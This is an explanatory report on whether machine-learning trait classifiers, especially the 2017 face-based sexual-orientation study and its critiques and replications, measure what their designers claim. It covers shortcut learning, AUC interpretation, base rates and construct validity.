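# Whether Machine-Learning Classifiers Measure the Traits Their Designers Say They Measure

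## What a trait classifier does and what its accuracy shows

A trait classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a photograph, a scan or a piece of text and guesses a trait of the person it came from, such as whether they are extraverted or how they vote. A trait is a lasting characteristic that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have built such models for personality, for political views and, in a 2017 study that started a long dispute, for sexual orientation. They usually add a stated explanation, which is an account of what the model detects, such as a difference in face shape, and why that should correlate with the trait. High accuracy is good evidence that the model has found something in its input that correlates with the answers recorded for each person, but it is much weaker evidence that the stated explanation is right.

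### From a photograph to a score

Most of these models share one design. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) describes it in enough detail to follow a single picture through the process. Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, tested whether ordinary face-recognition software could separate liberals from conservatives. He used one profile picture for each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain, taken from Facebook and a dating website.

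Kosinski ran each of those pictures through Face++, a commercial program that finds the face and draws a box around it. He excluded pictures with several faces or with a box under 70 pixels wide. He cropped the rest tightly to the box, to limit the influence of the background, and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. VGGFace2, a neural network pretrained on more than 3.3 million other face images, then turned each one into a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding. Similar faces get similar embeddings, and people normally use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The numbers are not labeled with features such as "jaw width" or "smile".

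Up to here politics has played no part. It comes in with the label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, which in this study was each person's own description of their politics. Kosinski fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈))

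The x's are the numbers in the embedding. Fitting the model means finding the weights w and the constant b that give, for example, self-described conservatives high scores and self-described liberals low ones. Kosinski split the sample into thirty parts and scored each part with a model fitted on the other twenty-nine, so that no model scored a person whose data it was fitted on. He also tried replacing the regression with a deep neural network, and with a simple ratio between each face's average similarity to liberal faces and its average similarity to conservative faces. Both did about as well as the regression, so whatever separates the two groups was already in the embedding, and a simple method was enough to find it.

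The labels used to train a classifier are distinct from the trait it is meant to measure. Designers first define the attribute they want to capture, called the construct, and then look for recorded data that can stand in for it. Kosinski used self-descriptions. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read faces for the four either-or scales of the Myers-Briggs personality test, using vote tallies from the Personality Database website as labels. These tallies record how a person strikes others. Chen and colleagues are careful to call their target "apparent personality", because a reader who sees only "personality from faces" could easily take the claim to be about the people photographed.

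### Why training picks up features nobody intended

Nothing in the fitting procedure refers to the construct. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this in a form that is easy to check. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Write the label y as +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)], its average product with the label, is above zero. In the simplest version of training, the computer looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

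−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

A feature affects the expression only through how strongly it is associated with the label. If the two classes are equally large and the overall size of the weights is fixed, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its correlation with the label. For example, if jaw shape has a correlation of 0.1 and camera height has one of 0.2, camera height gets twice the weight. Logistic regression uses a different loss, so its weights also depend on the overlap between features, but they still don't depend on what a feature means.

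The features that make a classifier accurate can be invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary images very slightly until an existing classifier put each one in a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images in the new training set looked plainly mislabelled. A new model trained on them still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, because it had learned from the faint patterns in the altered images.

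The features a model uses are the properties of the input that change its output when someone changes them. A confound is a third factor that is associated with both the input and the label, so it can produce accuracy without the claimed connection. Age is a confound in Kosinski's American samples, because it shows in the face and the conservatives tended to be older. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but that the designers did not mean the model to use. In photographs of people, many possible shortcuts are part of self-presentation, or how people choose to appear, which includes grooming, glasses, expression, pose and lighting.

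The worry is older than machine learning. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand spoken questions until observers noticed that he failed whenever he could not see the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the standard statement of the problem for neural networks in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had used location and ignored shape.

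At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures of the same kind can tell these rules apart, however many pictures it has, because every rule gives the right answer on all of them. This matters for trait classifiers because their headline accuracy nearly always comes from setting aside part of one collection and testing on that part. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in part by a metal token on the film, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

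Six years later, larger datasets have not removed the problem, and some of the shortcuts are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by the object shown, using 22 different JPEG settings. They correlated the setting with the kind of object, weakly in some versions and strongly in others, and trained a network on each version. As the correlation grew stronger, the network became less accurate on the original test photographs but more accurate on test photographs with the same correlation, so a designer who ran only the second test would have thought the model was improving.

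Such correlations also arise without anyone creating them deliberately. Stojnić and colleagues found that, among some 40 million web images that still carried their camera data, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They studied general-purpose image networks, so their result is a reason to check a face network's embedding for traces of the camera, but doesn't show that it contains any.

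### What an AUC of 0.81 means

Papers on trait classifiers often report an AUC ("area under the curve") as a percentage and call it accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kosinski's main result, 72% for American dating-site users, is an AUC, which means the classifier ranks a randomly chosen liberal and a randomly chosen conservative in the right order 72% of the time.

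An AUC of 0.81 therefore does not mean that the model labels 81% of people correctly. In the pairwise task somebody has already guaranteed that exactly one of the two people belongs to each class, and nobody gives that guarantee about a stranger in a crowd. The AUC also involves no decision. To label a single person, a user of the model must choose a threshold and flag everyone who scores above it. Two further numbers then describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. (In practice "with the trait" means "with the label".)

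Getting from an AUC to these numbers takes an assumption about how the scores are spread. The usual one is that scores in each group follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₀ and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the formula, as given in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, is

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Let both groups have the same spread and call the distance between their averages d, in standard deviations. The formula shrinks to AUC = Φ(d/√2), and an AUC of 0.81 gives a d of about 1.24. Now put the threshold halfway between the two averages. It lies 0.62 standard deviations from each, and Φ(0.62) is about 0.73. Sensitivity and specificity are both about 73%. By the same arithmetic Kosinski's 72% comes to about 66% at the midpoint.

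How far a flag can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the group who have the trait. For example, if 50 people in a group of 1,000 have the trait, the base rate is 5%. This figure is illustrative, not an estimate for any real trait.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 254 | 696 | 950 |
| Total | 291 | 709 | 1,000 |

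Of the 291 people the model flags, 37 (13%) have the trait. In a sample of 500 people with the trait and 500 without it, 73% of the people flagged by the same model at the same threshold would have the trait. Researchers often test on groups of similar size (Kosinski's American dating sample had 463,367 conservatives and 399,403 liberals), and a reader who expects the same reliability for a rare trait will be badly misled.

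A higher threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but it misses more people who have the trait. If the user flags only people who score at least two standard deviations above the average for those without the trait, about 33 of the 1,000 are flagged. About 11 of them, roughly a third, have the trait. The other 39 of the 50 people with the trait are missed.

Overall accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, can make a classifier look worse than it is when the trait is rare. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* gives it as sensitivity times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. In the example that is 73%, whereas a model that labels everyone as lacking the trait scores 95% and is useless. Critics of Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang's 2017 study of sexual orientation made a similar argument, saying that calling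 every man straight would be right about 93% of the time, while the study's best model scored 91%. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang accept the comparison but reply that raw accuracy is the wrong measure for a small group. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are nine of the top ten. Ten men chosen at random would include fewer than one gay man on average.

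Their answer is sound, though they concede more than they need to. Their 91% is an AUC, while the critics' 93% is the share of labels that were correct, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Under the equal-spread assumption, an AUC of 0.91 means that about 83% of labels are correct when the cutoff is at the midpoint.

An AUC also applies only to the people it was calculated on. On the dating site, about half of those who answered the question on politics chose "centrist", "don't know" or another option outside the liberal and conservative ones, and Kosinski left them out. His 72% is for pairs of one declared liberal and one declared conservative. A tool used on the whole site would also have to score the people he left out.

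### Three questions that accuracy runs together

An AUC measures how well a classifier's score predicts the label, provided it is calculated on people outside the training data. The score from Kosinski's classifier clearly predicts the label. When he trained the classifier on one of his four samples and tested it on another, the AUC still averaged 68%, so the signal was not peculiar to one website or country.

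The AUC doesn't show which features produce the score. Kosinski measured some nameable features separately and found that head orientation alone predicted politics with an AUC of 58%, and that head orientation, expression, glasses and facial hair together reached 59%. The classifier reached 73% on the same Facebook users. He concluded that it used many more features than he had measured, which seems right, but the figures don't identify them. Nor do they show that the classifier used head orientation, since a feature can predict the label without affecting the model's output. Kosinski acknowledged that better measurements of pose, expression and other temporary features might account for the whole result.

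*Do those features reflect the trait?* Suppose an auditor established that the classifier responds to head angle. The liberals in the sample tended to face the camera more directly. That could come from their outlook, their age, or their friends' habits when taking pictures, and the AUC would be the same in each case. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence from outside the test set. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

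A higher score does little to show what a model measures. Chen and colleagues' model had an AUC of 74%, averaged over the four Myers-Briggs scales, which was slightly above Kosinski's, but its labels recorded the impressions of voters. Two models can also have the same label and error rate and still disagree. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two models to infer air temperature from different sets of chemical sensors. Their errors were about equally large, yet they disagreed with each other in a pattern that changed with the temperature. Thermometers can resolve a disagreement about temperature, but there is no comparable instrument for extraversion.

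Prediction is sometimes enough. Kosinski's concern was privacy, and he argued that it therefore matters little whether bone structure or the tilt of the head exposes someone's politics. That is a fair argument about privacy, but a claim that faces differ by political outlook, or that a score measures someone's personality, needs an answer to all three questions.

This report first looks at the 2017 study, to which most of the checks were applied, and then covers the checks in the order an auditor would run them. The auditor writes down the claim, finds out what the labels record, and asks whether the classes come from different kinds of images. The auditor then removes cues, compares the model with simpler ones, and changes one feature of an image at a time. The next steps are to examine heat maps and the model's internal activity, and then to compare the model with other measures and with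 retrained copies. Trait scores drawn from text, and those given to language models, need their own versions of these checks.

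## The sexual-orientation study and the dispute over what its classifier used

In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski released a paper reporting that a computer could tell gay people from straight people in dating-site photographs more accurately than human judges could. *The Economist* put the work on its cover, and two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it "junk science". The final version appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, under a title that begins *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans*. Several critics accepted the reported accuracy but disputed the paper's explanation for it. Two other researchers then collected their own photographs and tried to find out what such a classifier responds to, so this case includes most of the steps of an audit.

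### The design and the headline numbers

Wang and Kosinski used public profiles from one American dating site. They labeled users gay if their profiles said they were looking for a partner of the same sex and straight if they were looking for the opposite sex, and left out bisexual people. They located each face with Face++, which Kosinski later used in his study of politics, and discarded pictures that showed several people or a face turned away from the camera. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, removed users who did not look adult and white. Wang and Kosinski then dropped more users to make the gay and straight groups similar in size and age. That left 35,326 photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women.

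The embedding came from VGG-Face, a network that researchers at the University of Oxford had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It turns a cropped face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and fitted separate logistic regressions for men and women. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, pointed out in 2017 that fast.ai's introductory course teaches this technique first, and that such a model trains in under 20 seconds on a server that rents for 90 cents an hour.

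The classifier's AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph per person, and 91% and 83% with five. Human judges scored 61% and 54% from the same photographs. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled faces and the judges had studied none. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, compares the contest to blackjack. If a program with long practice at the game beat a group of novices, nobody would infer that it could see through the backs of the cards. The novices saw the same cards but made worse bets. Similarly, a judge may notice that one man wears a baseball cap and the other wears glasses without knowing how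 much each should shift the guess. Howard's remedy is to let the judges study labelled examples first. Without that step, the comparison shows only that a trained model beats untrained people, which isn't very surprising.

### From accuracy to hormones

Wang and Kosinski said that much of the classifier's signal lay in fixed facial features, and they offered its high accuracy as confirmation. They never said that it used bone structure alone, and their abstract mentions both nose shape and grooming style. Their argument depends on VGG-Face, a network that recognises the same person in different pictures. Its output should not depend on things that change between pictures, such as a smile or a haircut, so a classifier built on that output should have little except fixed features to use.

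They explained the fixed part with the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, gay men had less exposure than other men to androgens (male sex hormones) before birth, and lesbians had more than other women. Androgens also shape the face, so gay men should have, on average, smaller jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians should differ from straight women in the opposite direction.

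As part of the evidence for this, Wang and Kosinski averaged the 100 faces that the classifier ranked most likely to be gay and the 100 it ranked least likely, and the averages differ roughly as the theory predicts. But these faces are the extremes, and they may look quite unlike those of gay and straight people in the middle of the ranking. Calling Bullshit proposed dividing all the photographs into two pools at random, training a classifier to separate the pools, and averaging the faces in each pool that it classified with the most confidence. This control would have been easy to run, and if its two averages also looked different, the original pair would be weak evidence for the theory.

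They had a better argument based on the outline of the face. Face++ marks 83 points on each face, 19 of them along its contour. A regression that used only the distances between the contour points had an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women. People can't change the outline of their face as easily as they can shave or take off their glasses, so this result seems to rule out grooming as the explanation. The way the photographs were taken could still explain it, because the outline in a photograph also depends on the position of the camera, the angle of the head and whether the person was smiling. A biologist comparing head shapes would use a three-dimensional scan, and according to Calling Bullshit, no known study had used one to link face shape to actual orientation.

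The most informative test measured femininity directly. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes how Wang and Kosinski trained a second network to tell men from women, then used the probability it assigned to a face being female as a measure of that face's femininity. On average, gay men's faces were rated more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces more masculine than straight women's. Yet when Wang and Kosinski used models aimed at gender alone to identify gay people, the models scored only 57% for men and 58% for women.

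Compared with the classifier's single-photograph results, the gender models account for 7 of the 31 percentage points above chance for men (a bit under a quarter) and 8 of the 21 for women (a bit under two fifths). This comparison is the most favorable to the idea that gender-atypical faces explain the classifier's accuracy, because the single-photograph results are the lower ones.

Even this is too generous, because the points do not add up in that way. The formula from the previous section, AUC = Φ(d/√2), turns each figure into a distance d between the two groups' average scores. For men, 57% gives a d of 0.25 and 81% gives 1.24. If the gender score is independent of everything else the classifier uses, the squares of the distances add up:

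1.24² = 0.25² + (distance from everything else)²

The last term comes to about 1.21, which corresponds to an AUC of about 80%. Removing only the gender score would therefore lower the classifier's AUC from 81% to about 80% for men and, by the same calculation, from 71% to about 70% for women.

A network trained to separate men from women may measure differences among men poorly, so a better measure of femininity might predict sexual orientation more accurately. But the network's input also included makeup, hair and expression, so part of the 57% and 58% may not come from bone structure, and the hormone theory depends on the part that does. Unless someone finds a much better measure of femininity, most of the classifier's accuracy must come from something the theory does not cover.

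Wang and Kosinski's statements about the theory vary. Andrews and colleagues quote the preprint as offering it "strong support". In their later author note, Kosinski and Wang write that they neither designed nor intended the study to explore the theory. They argue instead that the match with the theory supports the classifier, which some readers will find circular. Calling Bullshit adds that the study could not have refuted the theory. If gay and straight faces had looked alike, the theory's supporters could have said that the hormones act mainly on behaviour. And if the faces do differ in shape, the cause could equally be genes that affect both face and orientation, or differences in diet and exercise.

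### Eyeshadow, glasses and the height of the camera

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell soon offered a rival account in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell were machine-learning researchers at Google, and Todorov was a psychologist at Princeton who studied first impressions of faces. The three noticed other details in the same averaged faces. The average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man had traces of glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation, and the answers largely matched the pictures.

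They then showed how far a single answer goes. Take one straight woman and one lesbian. If exactly one of them wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one, and otherwise toss a coin. This rule is right 63% of the time. It is worth seeing where the number comes from, because the same arithmetic works for any yes/no feature. Let s be the share of straight women who wear eyeshadow and g the share of lesbians who do. The rule is right without a coin when the straight woman wears it and the lesbian does not, which happens with probability s(1 − g). It is wrong without a coin with probability g(1 − s). In all other pairs it is right half the time:

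accuracy = s(1 − g) + ½[1 − s(1 − g) − g(1 − s)]

accuracy = ½ + ½(s − g)

The accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates, so an accuracy of 63% implies a gap of 26 percentage points. Rates of 60% and 34% would produce that gap, as would 40% and 14%. In the first case, more than a third of lesbians wear eyeshadow and two fifths of straight women do not, so the stereotype is often wrong even though its accuracy sounds respectable.

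A real physical difference can predict sexual orientation much less accurately. In the survey, 10% of the 253 lesbians were taller than five feet nine inches, compared with 5% of the 3,333 straight women. Lesbians were twice as likely to be tall, but the gap was only 5 percentage points, so the formula gives an accuracy of 52.5%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got 51% when they guessed from height alone.

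A simple linear model reached 70% when it used the eyeshadow question and six others, which covered makeup in general, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking how one looks in glasses, and working outdoors. That figure varied by about 3 points either way over 500 random splits of the data, so it can't be distinguished from the 71% that VGG-Face and a regression achieved from one photograph of each woman.

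This is the strongest result in the rival account, but it shows only that self-presentation is enough to reach such an accuracy, not that the classifier used it. The result also comes from people's answers about their habits, not from a record of what they wore in their profile pictures, and a cropped face doesn't show whether someone likes wearing glasses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the comparison only for women, although the classifier did better on men.

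Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low exposure to androgens, and straight men's darker skin from testosterone. The survey confirmed that straight men under 31 were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee. But the difference disappeared among men in their forties, which fits a change in fashion better than a lasting effect of hormones before birth. Straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker skin. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, suggest that the difference in brightness may instead arise because gay men edit their profile pictures more. The difference in wearing glasses also seems to come from choice rather than eyesight. Straight women under 40 wore contact lenses more often than women attracted to women, although the two groups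 reported poor eyesight at about the same rate.

None of this explains the result on face outlines, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that camera height had changed the apparent shape of the faces. Photographing a face from below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead shorter, which is close to the pattern that Wang and Kosinski called masculine. In the averaged faces, the nostrils are easier to see on the straight man than on the gay man, and harder to see on the straight woman than on the lesbian. That would fit straight men holding the camera low, straight women holding it high, and gay people of both sexes holding it level. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based this explanation on four blurry averaged faces and did not measure the camera angle of any photograph.

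The most damaging evidence against the original argument came from Tom White, a researcher at Victoria University in New Zealand. He trained simple classifiers on the output of VGG-Face, the same network the study had used. One told happy faces from neutral ones with an AUC of 92%, according to Howard, and another told happy from sad with 96%. A third picked out the faces turned to the right in 576 test images without an error. The embedding contains information about expression and pose, whatever it was trained to do, so high accuracy can't confirm that a classifier built on it reads fixed features. White's tests show that the orientation classifier could have used smiles and poses, but not whether it did.

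### What Leuner's replication found

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment on new photographs. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) used 20,910 images of 10,372 people from dating sites, this time without restricting race or country. Leuner rebuilt the VGG-Face classifier and the one that uses only distances between facial points. He added a third, whose input was each face shrunk to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. The AUCs were as follows.

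| What the model saw | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, three photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face embedding | 68% | 77% | 78% | 88% |
| Distances between facial points | 62% | 72% | 68% | 81% |
| 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% | 63% | 82% |

The prediction worked again on a fresh sample, though less well for men and better for women than in the original. The bottom row shows a surprising result. The model given only a picture of 25 squares, which is too coarse to measure a jaw, did about as well from one photograph as the model given only the geometry of the face. Such a grid can reflect more than colour, since a beard would darken the lower squares. Still, the result shows how much a classifier can get from brightness and colour, which depend on makeup, lighting and the phone as well as on skin.

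Some of Leuner's other results count against the rival account, because beards and glasses mattered little to the classifier's accuracy for men. In his sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, and applying the eyeshadow formula to that gap gives an accuracy of only 56.5%. When he balanced the sample so that half of each group had facial hair, the VGG-Face model still reached 67%, one point below its usual score. Gay and straight men wore glasses equally often, at 20%, which contradicts the survey, and the model again reached 67% when he balanced the sample for glasses. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but there were too few straight women with glasses to repeat the test.

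Camera height also did poorly as an explanation. Leuner used head angles from Face++ and found that the up-and-down angle had a correlation of 0.03 with sexual orientation in men and 0.10 in women. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of r means their averages are about 2r standard deviations apart, so these correlations correspond to AUCs of about 52% and 56%. The differences are in the directions Agüera y Arcas and colleagues predicted, but they are far too small to explain the whole result.

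However, Leuner's conclusion that head pose is not correlated with orientation is too strong. In men, sideways tilt had a correlation of 0.16 with orientation, which corresponds to an AUC of about 59%, half as far above chance as his full model's. He also excluded photographs in which the head pointed more than 10 degrees up or down, or more than 15 degrees to the side, which would have weakened any correlation with those two angles. Finally, he tested each angle separately, but a classifier can combine them.

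Leuner's best-known experiment used portraits that Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had taken of themselves. Each had posed twice, once to fit a straight stereotype and once to fit a gay one, changing glasses and camera height, as well as facial hair for the men and makeup for Mitchell. If the classifiers relied on those cues, the labels should have changed between the two pictures, but all three of Leuner's models gave both pictures of each person the same label. He calculated the chance of nine matching pairs as 1 in 512.

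That calculation treats every label as a coin toss, which is a poor assumption. If a model labels nine out of ten photographs straight regardless of what they show, two pictures will get the same label 82% of the time, and nine pairs in a row will match about one time in six. VGG-Face was also designed to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person, so matching labels are to be expected. The score may have changed a lot between pictures without crossing the threshold. Most importantly, the model given only coloured squares was as consistent as the others, and it could not have been using bone structure. Leuner notes that each pair had similar lighting and backgrounds and the same colour of clothing. The experiment is a fair objection to the idea that glasses and a low camera decide the label, but six photographs of three people can't show much more than that.

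The replication also weakens the hormone explanation, though it is seldom cited for this. In the original study, the outline of the face predicted sexual orientation at least as well as any other part, and this result seemed the hardest to explain by grooming. It did not repeat in Leuner's study, where the outline was among the worst predictors for men and the very worst for women. The eyes predicted best for women, and the nose was no use for men. If prenatal hormones left a consistent mark on the jaw, the jaw should matter in both samples. The samples are not strictly comparable, however, because Leuner's subjects were more varied in ancestry and the straight women included some who were transgender.

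Another problem affects every result in the table. All of Leuner's photographs of straight people came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so he added a site for gay men and another for lesbians, which supplied about nine tenths of the photographs of gay people he downloaded before picking his final sample. If the sites compress or resize pictures differently, a model could do well by detecting which site a photograph came from. Leuner mentions compression as a possible cause of the colour differences but did not test for it. Unlike the original sample, his was also not matched for age. The median age was 24 for gay men and 26 for straight men.

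### What the edge of the picture gives away

The clearest evidence that something other than the face contributes to the classifier's predictions comes from *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022). Wang compared how gay and straight people presented themselves on a dating site, then altered the images to test how well a classifier could still predict sexual orientation from them. Gay users were more likely to wear glasses, and gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

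In one test, Dawei Wang masked more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. The remaining pixels still predicted sexual orientation at rates significantly above chance. In another test, he blurred each image until only three numbers were left, the overall brightness of red, green and blue, and these also predicted orientation.

No theory of facial development explains why a border of wallpaper or sky would help predict sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang had defended the original study partly by arguing that they cropped out the background and that heat maps showed the classifier using the face. Even a tight crop evidently leaves enough background to be useful. However, in a large sample, even an AUC of 52% would count as above chance. Leuner had shrunk his pictures to a single coloured pixel, which is also three numbers, and found that with one photograph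 per person the result was barely better than guessing. The border and colour results prove that there is some signal outside the face, but not that this signal is most of what a classifier uses when the whole face is available.

Kosinski and Wang list the studies by Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications of their own. They are right with respect to classification accuracy.

*Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, December 2024) raises a separate doubt about the original data. It presents a reanalysis that an anonymous psychologist had sent to Gelman. The reanalysts shuffled the shared data five million times and repeated the published procedure for selecting users each time. The procedure always selected between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the original paper reports 3,947. It selected between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, but the paper reports 3,441. When the reanalysts shuffled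 a later version of the data once and refitted the classifier, every AUC was below 57%.

That last result would be very serious if it held up, but it needs checking first. Gelman had not examined the raw data or run the code. To protect people's privacy, the original researchers had removed some variables and added a little random noise to others before sharing the data. Gelman remarks that a little noise should not bring 81% down to 57%. A mistake in the reshuffling could explain the drop if it separated the faces from their labels. For now, the mismatch in the counts is a good reason to distrust the published account of how the sample was put together. The claim that orientation can be predicted from dating photographs now has support beyond that sample.

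### Does the mechanism matter for privacy?

Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is the same whatever the classifier detects. This argument does not depend on hormones, and Kosinski later made it about politics too. They say they wanted to warn people, because companies and governments already use face recognition, and gay people can face violence or even execution if others learn of their orientation. Even if every difference came from grooming and lifestyle, they argue, many of those choices are unconscious, and people could not remove all the clues without changing how they live.

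Much of this is right, and some of the critics agree. Howard thought it irresponsible to tell people that a computer can't tell whether they are gay, when the method takes so few resources. Dawei Wang's results strengthen the warning, because people who blur or mask a photograph may still reveal more than they intended. He concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting them. People can't rely on AI companies' safeguards either. A regression on an embedding has none, and Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) found in *Physiognomy Revisited* that image models from Google and OpenAI mostly refuse to guess a person's orientation but often redraw a face to "look gay" when asked.

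The source of the classifier's signal affects who is at risk. If the signal came from bone structure, it would also appear in a passport photograph or a frame from a street camera, and a man who had told nobody he was gay would be as exposed as anyone else. If it comes from how people present themselves on a dating site, it comes from people who have already said that they are gay and want possible partners to notice. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an early study in which human judges identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted of themselves, but 52% from pictures friends had posted. A classifier might lose accuracy in the same way, but nobody in this dispute tested one on passport photographs or on people who were hiding their orientation.

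Wang and Kosinski also tested their classifier outside the dating site, but that test can't answer this question. They collected about 900 Facebook photographs of white men who said they were interested in men and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". These men were very open about their orientation. Wang and Kosinski had no way to identify straight men on Facebook, so they compared the gay Facebook users with straight users of the dating site, which meant that the two groups differed in website as well as orientation. They reported an accuracy of 74%.

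### Which claims survive

Howard's 2017 summary was that in some situations a neural network can tell some photographs of gay dating-site users from some photographs of straight ones. Replications have since strengthened the evidence for this, and the finding is enough to justify a warning about pictures that people post of themselves. There is no good evidence that the computer detects something in faces that people can't see, because nobody gave the human judges the same training.

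The hormone explanation has the weakest support. Femininity, as the gender network measured it, accounts for little of the accuracy, and the result on face outlines did not replicate in a second sample. Gay and straight faces could still differ slightly in average shape, and this could add a little to the classifier's score. None of these studies could have ruled that out.

The border pixels are strong evidence that self-presentation contributes, as the rival account claims, but its particular list of cues is less well supported. Eyeshadow and the other traits covered by the survey would be enough to explain the single-photograph result for women. For men, beards, glasses and camera height together seem to give an accuracy well below the classifier's 81%. The source of the difference is still unknown, and could be lighting, photo editing, expression, the shape of the face, or several of these.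 Measuring the contribution of the face itself would require photographing gay and straight people in the same room with the same camera, without makeup or glasses and with neutral expressions, or preferably scanning their heads in three dimensions, and then testing how accurately a classifier could still tell them apart.

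## Stating the claim and checking what the labels record

The dispute over sexual orientation dragged on partly because the two sides were often arguing about different claims. Kosinski and Wang pointed to their classifier's accuracy, which other researchers had reproduced, while many critics attacked the hormone theory. An auditor can avoid this by splitting the stated explanation into separate claims, and writing down what result would disprove each one, before looking at any results.

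### Four claims in one explanation

A full explanation of what a classifier detects usually contains four claims. The table applies them to jaw size in men, one of the features the 2017 study linked to prenatal hormones.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** the input predicts the label | Dating photographs predict which sex a man says he is looking for | An AUC close to 0.5 in a large sample of new people |
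| **Use:** the model uses feature F | The score depends on the size of the jaw | Changing only the jaw in a picture leaves the score where it was |
| **Reflection:** F reflects the trait | Gay men have smaller jaws on average | Head scans show no difference, or the opposite one |
| **Cause:** F and the trait share a named cause | Low exposure to androgens before birth leads to both | Exposure, measured independently, has no connection with jaw size or with orientation |

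Test accuracy is direct evidence only about the prediction claim. The cause claim is the most vulnerable of the four because it depends on the reflection claim. If head scans showed no difference in jaw size, there would be no such difference for hormones to cause.

A claim also needs a number that results could contradict. Almost any result is consistent with "much of the signal lies in fixed features", but an AUC below 65% would contradict "jaw measurements from head scans will give an AUC of at least 65%". Designers seldom state claims this precisely, so the auditor may have to write a precise version and ask whether they accept it.

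### What construct validity requires

Psychologists faced this problem with questionnaires long before anyone trained a face classifier. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of attributes that have no accepted standard to check them against. They imagined a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed a psychology exam. If people use X only to predict sweating, they need to report only the correlation and describe the experiment. Once somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition.

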